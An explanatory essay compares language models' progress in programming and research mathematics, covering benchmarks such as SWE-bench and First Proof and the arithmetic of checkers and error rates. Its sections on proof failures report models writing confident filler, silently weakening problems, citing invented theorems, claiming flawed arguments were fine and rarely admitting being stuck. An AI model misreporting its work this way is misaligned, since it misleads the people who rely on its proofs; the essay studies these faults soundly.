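# Why language models became good at programming before research mathematics

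## The explanation and what it predicts

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next piece of text, usually with further training to carry out tasks such as answering questions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made such models familiar to the public. For the next three years, they were useful for programming but poor at mathematics. They could often write a short program, such as one to rename a folder of photographs, that the user could run straight away. When asked for a proof, they often produced a confident page of mathematics with a false step in the middle.

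The gap seems odd because programming and proof have a lot in common. Both require exact reasoning in symbols, and the Curry–Howard correspondence precisely matches proofs with programs. In *Thinking Machines*, a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025) remark that success at coding did not carry over to proving, though one would expect it to. In *Large Language Models in Math*, the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2025) found models helpful for writing small programs to test examples but unhelpful for coming up with proofs.

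Vince Vatter describes one such failure in *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*. He asks his first-year students to show that any n+1 whole numbers chosen from 1, 2, ..., 2n+1 include two that are relatively prime, meaning that they share no divisor greater than 1. GPT-5 Instant, the quick version of OpenAI's 2025 model, nearly always began well. Neighbouring numbers are relatively prime, so it split the list into the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, with 2n+1 left over. Choosing both numbers of a pair gives the two numbers needed, but it is also possible to choose one number from each of the n pairs and the leftover, and the proof has to cover that case. Sometimes the model's proof left out 2n+1. At other times it wrote that 2n+1 is odd and therefore relatively prime to every even number, which is false, since 9 and 6 share the divisor 3.

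The correct ending takes one line, because any choice of one number from each pair includes 1 or 2, and 2n+1 is relatively prime to both. Vatter never saw the quick model find this in dozens of tries, though the same model could correctly outline why half of all primes have the form x² + 3y², a proof that takes years of coursework to understand. OpenAI's slower version usually solved the first-year problem. It wrote the same flawed proof, noticed the flaw, failed to fix it and started again.

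### Models, programs and proofs

Language models learn in stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and code, split into tokens, which are units about the size of a short word or part of one. The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts it towards the token that actually came next, whether or not the text is true.

After pretraining, which favours likely text, the model is trained with reinforcement learning. It attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, so the training can only be as good as the scoring. The score may come from people's preferences between two answers, or from a checker, which is an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects an output.

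Programming has many checkers. A compiler, which translates a program into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it can catch errors that the compiler misses. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year compiles and passes tests on 2023 and 2024. It fails a test on 1900, because century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. The program gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so tests limited to those years would miss the error.

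A proof is a chain of reasoning that ends at the statement being proved. Mathematicians mostly write informal proofs, which use ordinary mathematical prose and leave readers to fill in the steps that the author thought too obvious to include. A formal proof spells out every step in a computer language so that a program, called a proof assistant, can check it. Lean is the proof assistant that researchers use most with language models. Research mathematics means work on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Until 2026, language models had done much better on exercises and competition problems than on research.

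### The four premises

The usual explanation for the gap comes down to four premises.

1. Abundant data. Models have seen a great deal of code and far less proof. Hodges (2025), in *Why AI agents are so good at coding*, puts the open-source code available for training at around 100 billion lines, on a back-of-the-envelope count, and adds some 20 million questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Libraries of formal proof are smaller by several orders of magnitude, and Asperti and colleagues call this difference the standard explanation, though they think the gap would survive larger proof collections.

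2. Standard requests. Most programming requests resemble something that programmers have written many times before. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, points out that the same idioms and algorithmic templates recur from project to project, so what a model learns from one body of code helps it with another. A research question in mathematics has no earlier answer to resemble.

3. Output that works without understanding. A program can do its job even if its author has no idea why it works, so reproducing a familiar pattern may be enough. A proof consists of reasons. A text can have the surface form of a proof, which is to say the wording, layout and style, and still prove nothing. Vatter's name for this is "proof-shaped filler".

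4. Tolerance of errors. A program with a mistake in it may still be worth having, like the leap-year program, and a failed test helps its author find the fault. One false step in a proof leaves the conclusion unproved, however good the other steps are.

This explanation combines arguments from several writers, none of whom argues for all four parts, and some parts fit better than others. Asperti and colleagues come closest to the whole, covering the data, the reliance on familiar patterns and the errors. Zhao adds the recurrence of templates, Hodges covers the programming half, and the mathematicians supply most of the case about proof.

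Training data is scarce for formal proof, but models have trained on plenty of informal mathematics, in textbooks, lecture notes, research papers and question-and-answer sites. Vatter's first-year problem had been on one of those sites for over a decade, with a correct answer posted eight minutes after the question. GPT-5 Instant's attempts therefore didn't fail because nobody had written the proof down. The premise about standard requests can't explain the failure either, since homework is a very standard request. The remaining explanations are understanding and error.

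The writers differ on how well models understand code. Asperti and colleagues think that a model keeps track of what a program is doing by relying on regularities in the code it has seen, and that this ability breaks down when the code departs from familiar templates. Zhao stresses that a compiler rejects code that merely looks right, so a model that learns from working code has to learn what makes code valid. Both can be true. A compiler checks grammar and the matching of types (it rejects a program that adds a number to a name, for example), but it doesn't check whether the program does what it was meant to do, so the leap-year program compiles without errors.

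"Tolerance" is also a slightly misleading word for code's advantage. Compilers are very strict, and Zhao begins by observing that a single misplaced character can make a whole program useless. But mistakes in code tend to show up quickly, often with a line number, and changing a line or two may fix them. To check an informal proof, a person has to read every line. Hodges counts the ease of checking code as a separate reason for the success of coding models, but it belongs with the fourth premise, because errors matter less when they are easy to find.

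Length makes this worse. In the simplest case, a model gets each step of an argument right 99 times in 100, and its errors are independent. It would then get a ten-step argument right about nine times in ten, but a 300-step argument only about one time in twenty. Independence is a strong assumption, and a model that rereads its own work, as the slower GPT-5 did, can do better.

### Buzzard and Hamkins on proof

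Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, makes that case from experience. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his view that a delicate 150-page proof needs hundreds of steps, and that language models tend to fill the gaps with plausible filler. A human colleague who did this would damage their reputation, but a model has no reputation to lose, so nothing pushes it to admit that it is stuck.

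Buzzard distrusts human mathematicians as well as machines. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on his Xena Project blog, he recalls that nine years earlier he had stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details, around the time he discovered Lean. When he heard of a new counterexample in May 2026, he first asked whether anyone had formalised it in Lean. So his objection applies to long informal proofs by anyone, though it is stronger when the author has nothing at stake. It would not apply to a model that wrote its proofs in Lean. He was still making the argument in July 2026, days after a model had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem. That refutation was a single example that others could check by calculation, so it is poor evidence either way about long proofs.

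Joel David Hamkins, a logician and philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, bases his argument on how the models work. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse*, from the end of 2025, he says he had tried several systems, including paid ones, and found them basically no help with mathematics. They gave him "garbage answers" and, when he pointed out the exact error, replied that the argument was fine. He found the same technology "amazingly powerful and helpful" for programming.

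He thinks a language model produces something that "sounds like a proof", whether or not the reasoning holds. To show how a fluent machine-written proof can mislead readers, he recalls that as a student he began typesetting his homework with LaTeX, the software that mathematicians use for their papers. Until then he had seen such typesetting only in published books, where the mathematics was almost always right. His own pages looked so much like a book that he stopped reading them critically, and his grades were terrible.

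This is a fair account of pretraining, which does reward text that resembles what people write. It is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a checker can reward an argument for being correct, and Hamkins exempts systems tied to Lean, which he says operate in a "totally different" way. He also concedes that mathematicians he respects were already getting useful help from models. He wondered whether the ideas in those cases really came from the mathematicians, and whether he lacked the knack for using the models.

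He makes two claims. The first is about the models of 2025, which he distinguishes from whatever might come later. The second is a doubt about whether methods grounded in "the way words appear on a page" can ever produce genuine mathematical insight. Better models could show that this doubt was mistaken, even if the first claim remained true of the 2025 models. The four premises can likewise describe either a stage in the development of language models or a limit on what they can do.

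### What each premise predicts

Each premise can be tested because it has consequences beyond the gap it was meant to explain, and most of these concern code as well as mathematics. For example, if models are weaker at research mathematics because there is less text about it, they should also struggle with programming languages that few people use.

| Premise | What it predicts | What would count against it |
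|---|---|---|
| Abundant data | Weakness wherever text is scarce | Strong work in a rare programming language or a small field |
| Standard requests | Weakness on unusual requests, in code too | Equal success on routine and unusual tasks |
| Output without understanding | Failure when familiar wording changes but the problem does not | Scores that hold up after rewording |
| Tolerance of errors | Failure on long arguments, worse with length | Long proofs that are correct throughout |

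Researchers look for such effects with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A single low score rarely shows which difficulty caused it, because a hard research problem is usually unusual, long and little written about. Changing one of these factors while holding the others fixed is more informative. Formal proof is a useful case because text is scarce but the checker is complete. If the premise about data is right, the scarcity should make models do badly, but being able to try again after every rejection gives them some protection against their own errors.

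In May 2026, a model from OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Now that models have solved famous open problems, researchers can test all four predictions against successes as well as failures.

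## Graded tests of code and of proof, 2021 to 2026

Researchers grade a model's code by running unit tests on it, so grading a thousand answers costs little and anyone can repeat it. Grading an informal proof requires either an expert, who is slow and expensive, or another language model, which is fast but misses errors. Many mathematics benchmarks avoid this problem by asking for a final answer, such as a number, which a program can compare with the correct one.

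These methods differ in strictness. Code that produces the right outputs passes even if it produces them for bad reasons, and a correct final answer counts even if the model guessed it. An expert reading a proof can fail it for a single unjustified step. Some of the difference between scores in code and mathematics therefore comes from the grading.

### Code run against tests

OpenAI researchers published HumanEval in 2021. They wrote its 164 short problems by hand so that the answers would not already be in the training data. Each problem gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts only if it passes every unit test, with about eight tests per problem. Codex, a version of GPT-3 further trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 itself solved none. When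 Codex could make 100 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of them, so a quick automatic check helps a lot when a model is often wrong. GPT-4 solved 67% in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 92% in June 2024, which left little room to tell the best models apart.

Most professional programming means changing a large program that already exists. SWE-bench, from 2023, tests this with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers have since resolved. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch is then graded with tests the model hasn't seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and others already pass and catch patches that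 break something else.

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) report in *SWE-Bench+* that at first a system using GPT-3.5 resolved only 0.17% of the issues, and that within a year the best system, Honeycomb, resolved about 22%. The team, at York University in Toronto, then examined patches from SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model open files, run commands and edit code. Using GPT-4, SWE-agent had produced 251 patches that passed every test. Three researchers independently read each patch and compared it with the developers' own fix.

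The official score of 12.47% counts 286 patches, but the team could confirm full passes for only 251 of them, or 10.9% of the benchmark. In 82 of those 251 cases, the issue or the comments below it already contained the solution. In another 78, the tests were too weak to reject a patch that was wrong or incomplete, or that changed a different part of the program from the developers' fix. That left 91 sound patches, or 4.0% of the benchmark. Copying a fix from a comment is not cheating, since a developer would read the comments too, but it doesn't show that a model can find a fix itself.

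Aleithan and colleagues also collected new issues, from November 2023 onwards, that the models could not have been trained on, and excluded any that contained their own solution. SWE-agent with GPT-4 resolved 0.55% of these. AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o resolved 3.83%, compared with 18.83% of the old issues. The new issues may have been harder, although the weakest system, which used GPT-3.5, did slightly better on them than on the old ones. The models of 2024 wrote short functions very well but failed on nearly every new issue from a real project.

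In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks with clearer descriptions and fairer tests. According to *UTBoost* (2025), 93 professional developers checked the tasks. They did not remove leaked solutions, and Aleithan and colleagues found such leaks in 37 of the 112 Verified tasks that SWE-agent with GPT-4 had passed. Verified nevertheless became the standard measure of coding ability. GPT-5 reached 74.9% in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9% that November.

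By February 2026 OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which makes models look worse than they are and the other better. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% of them had faulty tests or descriptions. Many of the faulty tests required a detail that the issue never mentioned. One required a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct fix that used another name failed. The faulty tasks, about 82 in all, make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% left little room to measure further progress.

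A model could score higher if it had memorized the answers, and some had. The tasks come from public projects, so the developers' fixes are in the training data. Given only a task's identification code, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new parameter that the task did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included the parameter's name and roughly when Django, the project involved, had introduced it.

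OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the same problems soon turned up there. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by October 2026 agents were approaching the benchmark's ceiling too, and OpenAI had estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The copy of each project that agents worked in also contained later versions of the code, including the fix. When another team blocked these leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Newer benchmarks such as FrontierCode try to measure whether code would satisfy a project's maintainers, which is a higher bar than passing tests.

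### From ChatGPT to the olympiads

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, a group of mathematicians and computer scientists gave it 728 prompts and graded each answer from 1 to 5 (Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT*). The prompts included exercises from graduate textbooks, olympiad problems, integrals, and proofs with a missing step for the model to fill in. The group concluded that ChatGPT often understood the question but was well below an average graduate student in mathematics.

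Frieder and colleagues asked ChatGPT to prove that 0x = 0 and a0 = 0 in any vector space, one of the first exercises in the subject. It earned 3 out of 5. Half of its argument more or less worked, but the other half wrongly called 0 the multiplicative identity, which is 1. As well as a mark, the researchers gave each answer error codes, somewhat like a compiler's error messages. They remark that the roles had been reversed, since the machine now wrote the text and a human had to be the compiler. Devising the prompts and marking the answers took them several hundred hours.

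Two years later, models could reason at length before answering and did well in competitions that ask only for a number. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues tested several of them on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for full proofs. They ran the test just after the contest, before any solutions could reach the training data. Experts graded each of the six problems out of seven points. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%.

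In July 2025, OpenAI reported that a general-purpose reasoning model had scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The competition's own markers gave the same score to an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini. Both models solved five of the six problems. Part of the improvement since the spring reflects a switch from public models to unreleased ones, and the contests were different. Still, five complete proofs in a new contest are hard to reconcile with the view that a language model can only imitate the look of a proof.

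Olympiad problems are easier than research in one respect, because problem setters choose ones with short solutions that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon, whereas a research question may have no short solution.

### Final answers and full proofs

The research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 to test mathematics at that level without having to mark proofs. Mathematicians wrote hundreds of new problems whose answers are numbers or other objects that a program can check. The best models solved under 2% of them at first, and OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 a month later.

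Checking the answer key was harder than checking models' answers against it. A human review that Epoch AI completed in June 2026 found errors in 42% of the 350 problems, according to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12. For more than a year, a model could lose marks for a correct answer to some of these problems.

A right answer can also come from a poor argument. The best measure of how often this happens is *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), which tests the same models on the same problems with both proofs and short answers. Its 77 problems come from research mathematicians, who describe 23 of them as open questions. A model can search the web and run mathematical software. It first writes a proof, which the mathematician who wrote the problem marks from 0 to 3 without knowing which model produced it. It then gives short answers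 to follow-up questions, and a program marks those answers.

In the 2026 edition, GPT-5.4 completely solved an estimated 49% of the problems and scored 75% on the short answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro completely solved 46%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each completely solved 32%.

One of the problems shows how the two scores can differ. It asks for a formula that counts a certain kind of three-edge network for every value of a parameter g. The formula must be closed, meaning that it has a fixed number of terms. The follow-up questions ask for the count when g is 3, 8 and 10,000. One model found the closed formula and earned full marks. Another found only a sum whose number of terms grows with g, and earned 2 out of 3. The second model still answered the follow-up questions correctly, because a computer can add up the sum.

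The marks for the proofs are rough. When Schmitt and colleagues had several people mark the same answers, the markers gave identical scores in 56.2% of cases and came within one point of each other in 89.6%. A mistake in the test software also cut short 5 of GPT-5.4's 39 graded attempts, so 49% may be slightly too low. Neither problem probably explains a gap of 26 points. Markers also found that 10% of solutions across all the models contained a basic conceptual misunderstanding, and that the models almost never reported being stuck.

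Expert marking doesn't scale, so Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, trained a model to mark proofs, using about 2,000 that experts had annotated. The model reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it finds no fatal error in any reading. The test has 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying examinations. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 64.5 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on the doctoral ones. GPT-5.2's score fell from 53.0 to 26.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 46.5 to 17.8. The average drop across all the models was 17.2 points.

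The scores are low partly because Kong and colleagues removed problems that several strong models could already prove reliably. The drop from one level to the next is more informative, although with only 45 doctoral problems, a few lucky or unlucky results move the doctoral score by several points.

Kong and colleagues also asked the models to judge 888 proofs that other models had written. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but recognised only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 recognised 73.3% of the invalid ones, but only 55.1% when it also had to explain the error correctly. Anyone who uses a language model to mark informal proofs has to expect it to accept some invalid ones, whereas a compiler makes no such mistakes about the rules it checks.

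### First Proof

The most careful test of research mathematics so far is *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which a group of university mathematicians set up in early 2026. They published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Most of the questions were lemmas, the smaller results proved on the way to a theorem. In the group's own trials, the best public models proved two. During the week in which anyone could try, OpenAI's answers appeared correct on five questions and those of Google DeepMind's Aletheia system on about six, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

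The organisers had no control over how those answers were produced. OpenAI later said that people had picked the best of several attempts for some problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, estimated that the models had together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, held in June 2026, in which the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours to answer ten unpublished problems without human help. Thirty experts met at Harvard to referee the answers without knowing which system had written them, and sorted them into the categories that journals use: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. *Nature* described the round as the first test to combine research-level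 questions, problems absent from the training data and formal marking by mathematicians.

ProofCouncil, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, did best. It calls GPT-5.5 Pro many times and also uses models from Google and Anthropic. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credits it with solving six or seven of the ten problems, depending on how one treats borderline cases, and credits ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own with four or five. Together, the four systems solved seven. The whole test cost $117 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and $3,186 with ProofCouncil, including $951 for a geometry problem on which no system made real progress.

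The systems did best on problems that resembled published results. Problem 2 was close to one that its author, Richard Schwartz, had solved in print, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Some followed his paper line by line, even using the same letters as labels, and two of the three never cited it. One referee, apparently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that his paper was missing when other papers were cited. This only partly fits the premise about standard requests, because on three other problems a system found an argument different from the human one, and its approach to Problem 5, in probability, impressed the referees.

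A problem counted as solved even if its proof needed minor revisions, and some of these proofs had small mathematical errors that a reader could readily correct. Journals apply the same standard to human authors. So errors matter less in research mathematics than the fourth premise suggests, provided that somebody can find and repair them.

The third round, in October 2026, allowed problems with longer proofs and gave negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave blank the problems they couldn't solve. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and several other models, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system.

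| Round | Longest human proof allowed | Public models without extra software | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 pages | 2 of 10, in the organisers' own trials | about 6 of 10 (Google DeepMind's Aletheia) |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | 4 or 5 of 10 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 6 or 7 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | 7 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) | 9 of 10 (ProofCouncil) |

The other entrants did much worse. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), MerLean solved four problems and Anthropic's entry, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three. Anthropic's system left five blank and got three of the other five right. Buzzard complained that nothing pushes a model to admit that it is stuck, but the negative marks may have done so here. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and the referees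 found major errors in all its answers.

First Proof has had only three rounds of ten problems, each with new problems and partly new rules. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematics, calls it probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but adds that it has not run long enough for anyone to extrapolate from it. The same system and the same company's public model did, though, each solve two more problems in October than in June, while the permitted proof length rose by half.

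### Putting code and proof side by side

In February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and the public models that the First Proof group tried had proved two lemmas out of ten. These scores are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in more than their subject. The programming tasks were old and public, and models had memorised some of the fixes, whereas the lemmas were unpublished. For First Proof's second round, the organisers also tried the candidate problems on several models beforehand and kept ten that those models had failed to solve. SWE-bench had no such filter. The closest programming equivalent to an unpublished lemma is a fresh issue, and GPT-4 solved 0.55% of those in 2024.

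Code and proofs are also graded differently. A unit test checks only a program's output, much as a final-answer test checks only the answer. A SWE-bench score is therefore best compared with a score like GPT-5.4's 75% on short answers. GPT-5.4's 49% on full proofs has no equivalent among the usual coding scores. When the York team read patches the way a referee reads a proof, nearly a third of those that had passed the tests were wrong, incomplete or in a different place from the real fix.

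The dates when models reached each level are a safer basis for comparing programming and mathematics than percentage scores. Models could reliably write short functions by the middle of 2024, write olympiad proofs by the middle of 2025 and prove most of the First Proof lemmas by October 2026. Mathematics seems to have trailed programming by a year or two, although nobody can say exactly which programming task is as hard as a given lemma. A lag that short looks more like a stage in the models' development than a limit on what they can do.

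### Recurring faults in the proofs

The proofs that failed tended to fail in the same few ways. Referees in the second round of First Proof complained that the systems wrote out the routine parts in great detail but rushed the hardest step, sometimes claiming that it followed from "standard arguments". *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, when they worked on research problems. The models also invented or misquoted theorems, and they dropped a plan at the first difficulty to start on another. Sometimes they altered the problem, for example by adding an assumption, and proved the easier version as if it were the original.

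*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) draws on the mathematicians' comments on failed answers in the first round. It lists invented citations, unsupported key claims, problems that the model had changed without saying so, and arguments whose parts are each correct but do not fit together. In a geometry question, for instance, a model showed how to smooth a surface near each of its corners but never checked that the separate smoothings agreed where they met. In a probability question, a model reasoned correctly from a false statement that it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory".

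Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then generated eight new proofs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. All eight reached a wrong or inadequate result and relied on at least one unsupported claim, but the two could not confirm that any citation was invented. Letting the model look up the literature, a common proposal for such failures, would not have helped here because there was no reference to look up. The sample is very small, with only three questions, and the model was already behind the best. However, the referees' complaints about far stronger systems in June suggest that the fault is more general.

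These faults bear on the third premise. "By a standard argument" is a normal phrase in a mathematics paper, where the author usually knows the argument, and a model trained to predict such papers will learn to write it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried to catch unsupported claims by searching for such phrases and asking another model to judge each one. The method caught four of the eight proofs. In most of the others, the model had used a real theorem in a setting where it doesn't hold, and no particular wording signals this error.

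An and colleagues designed their system, also called QED, to counter the faults they had seen. One model session writes the proof, and another checks it without seeing how the first arrived at it. The checker compares the statement word by word with the original problem and looks up the citations before going through the reasoning. QED solved 5 of 18 research projects that experts had proposed as unsolved, and some of the remaining 13 are long-standing open problems. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the checker accepted 17 candidate proofs and rejected 197, and the experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. That is encouraging, but even if one in six accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of 17 would contain no errors about one time in twenty.

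## Theoretical arguments about checking and error

A compiler can reject a faulty program within seconds, whereas the First Proof referees had to read every line. Several writers think this difference, more than the amount of training data, explains why models learned to program first. If they are right, models should have the same advantage in any task with a good automatic checker, including mathematics written in a form that a computer can check.

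### A worked example

Suppose a model gets each step of a 50-step argument wrong with probability e = 0.02, independently of the other steps. The argument is right only if every step is right, which happens with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the general rule, (1 − e)ⁿ for n steps, from the same assumptions.

Now give the model a checker that catches a share c = 0.9 of the wrong steps and never rejects a right one. The model redoes any step that the checker rejects. Each attempt at a step can end in three ways:

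- The step is right and the checker accepts it, with probability 1 − e = 0.98.
- The step is wrong and the checker misses the error, with probability e(1 − c) = 0.002.
- The step is wrong and the checker catches it, with probability ec = 0.018, so the model tries again.

The model moves on once the checker accepts a step. An attempt leads to acceptance with probability (1 − e) + e(1 − c), which simplifies to 1 − ec, or 0.982. The share of accepted steps that are wrong is therefore

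e(1 − c) / (1 − ec) = 0.002 / 0.982 ≈ 0.002.

If a model gets each step of an argument right 98% of the time, and a checker catches nine in ten wrong steps so that the model can retry them, each accepted step is right about 99.8% of the time. All the steps of a 50-step argument are then right about 90% of the time, since 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90, and the model needs only 51 attempts on average to produce them. The checker matters more as the argument gets longer. The chance of a fully correct argument drops to one half at about 34 steps without the checker and at about 340 with it. As long as errors are rare, a checker that misses one wrong step in ten lets the model write arguments about ten times as long with the same chance of being fully correct.

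Real checkers also reject some right steps. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the checker rejects a share r of the right steps, the share of wrong steps among the accepted ones is e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)], where e is the share of the model's steps that are wrong and c is the share of wrong steps the checker catches. (The first author is Zelin Zhao of Georgia Tech, not the Zhao who wrote *Why Code, Why Now*.) Even a checker that rejects half the right steps is worth having, although the model then needs about 102 attempts to finish 50 steps.

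| Checker | Wrong steps caught | Right steps rejected | Errors left per step | All 50 steps right | Even odds at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2% | 36% | 34 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as marker | 38% | 4% | 1.3% | 52% | 53 steps |
| Strict but wasteful | 90% | 50% | 0.4% | 82% | 170 steps |
| The worked example | 90% | 0% | 0.2% | 90% | 340 steps |
| Complete checker | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | no limit |

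The row for Claude Opus 4.8 uses the rates at which it accepted and rejected whole proofs in the tests by Kong and colleagues. Single steps may be easier or harder to judge, so the row is only a rough guide to what happens when a language model marks informal mathematics.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives a reason to expect models to do better as markers than that. A model checking a proof only has to judge each line, while a model writing one has to produce every formula correctly. If a model wrongly objects to 1 in 1,000 correct lines and fills in 1 in 100 missing pieces wrongly, it gets through 60 correct lines without a false objection 94% of the time, but fills in 60 pieces correctly only about 55% of the time. These error rates are illustrative, and the 94% applies only to correct proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 also did well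 on correct proofs, and its weakness was in noticing errors, which c measures.

The formula is not specific to code. The checker can be a compiler, a test suite, a proof assistant or a colleague. On this account, informal proof is at a disadvantage because its only good checkers are people.

### Errors in real models

The simple rule predicts some results well. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 steps, each of which multiplies a number of up to 16 digits by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the last 16 digits. They had measured an error rate of 4.9% per step, so they forecast that the model would get 44.8% of the chains right. It got 51 out of 100 right. However, errors were much more frequent at some points in the chains than at others, so the assumption of a single error rate was false even though the forecast was good.

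Concentrating errors in a few hard steps does not by itself make a long argument more likely to be correct. If each of 50 steps has a 2% chance of error, the chance that all 50 are right is about 36%. If five hard steps each have a 15.5% chance of error and the other 45 each have a 0.5% chance, the average is still 2%, but the chance that all 50 are right falls slightly, to 34%.

Some researchers nevertheless think that the clustering of errors defeats the exponential argument. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) traces that argument to Yann LeCun and to Dziri and colleagues, who raised it in 2023 about long outputs, treating each token as a step. It replies that only 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the rest become almost certain once enough text precedes them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) expresses this as a formula with one error rate for these key tokens and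 a much lower one for the others. But the formula gives a more hopeful result than the simple rule only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. A longer proof usually contains more steps that need thought, so its number of key tokens probably grows too.

When errors cluster in a few hard steps, checking does take less work. In the worked example, checking only the five hard steps would raise the chance of a fully correct argument from 34% to 73%. The First Proof referees' complaint about rushed hardest steps was serious partly because readers had the least detail to check where errors were most likely.

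Hard steps also undermine the formula's assumption that each new attempt is independent and has the same small chance of error. *LEAD* (2026) reports that errors in long puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps, where a model may well make the same mistake again. Asperti and colleagues describe the same problem in formal proof, where, after a failure, a model often proposes variations on a sequence of commands that cannot work.

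Voting among a model's repeated answers can sometimes replace a checker. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The test used twenty disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Models working alone usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues handled each move separately, sampled several answers from a language model, and accepted an answer once it led every other by a set number of votes. They also discarded answers with warning signs, such as a faulty format. The system made every move correctly, and small models were good enough.

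This result is impressive, but it depends on the puzzle's steps being known beforehand and on the right move being the most common answer at every step. If the system accepts an answer once it leads by three votes, a step that a model gets right 98% of the time goes wrong about once in 100,000 tries. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time, and always makes the same mistake otherwise, voting lowers its success rate to 23%. The system also counted answers as the same only if they matched exactly, which suits puzzle moves better than proof steps, because a correct proof step can be written in many ways.

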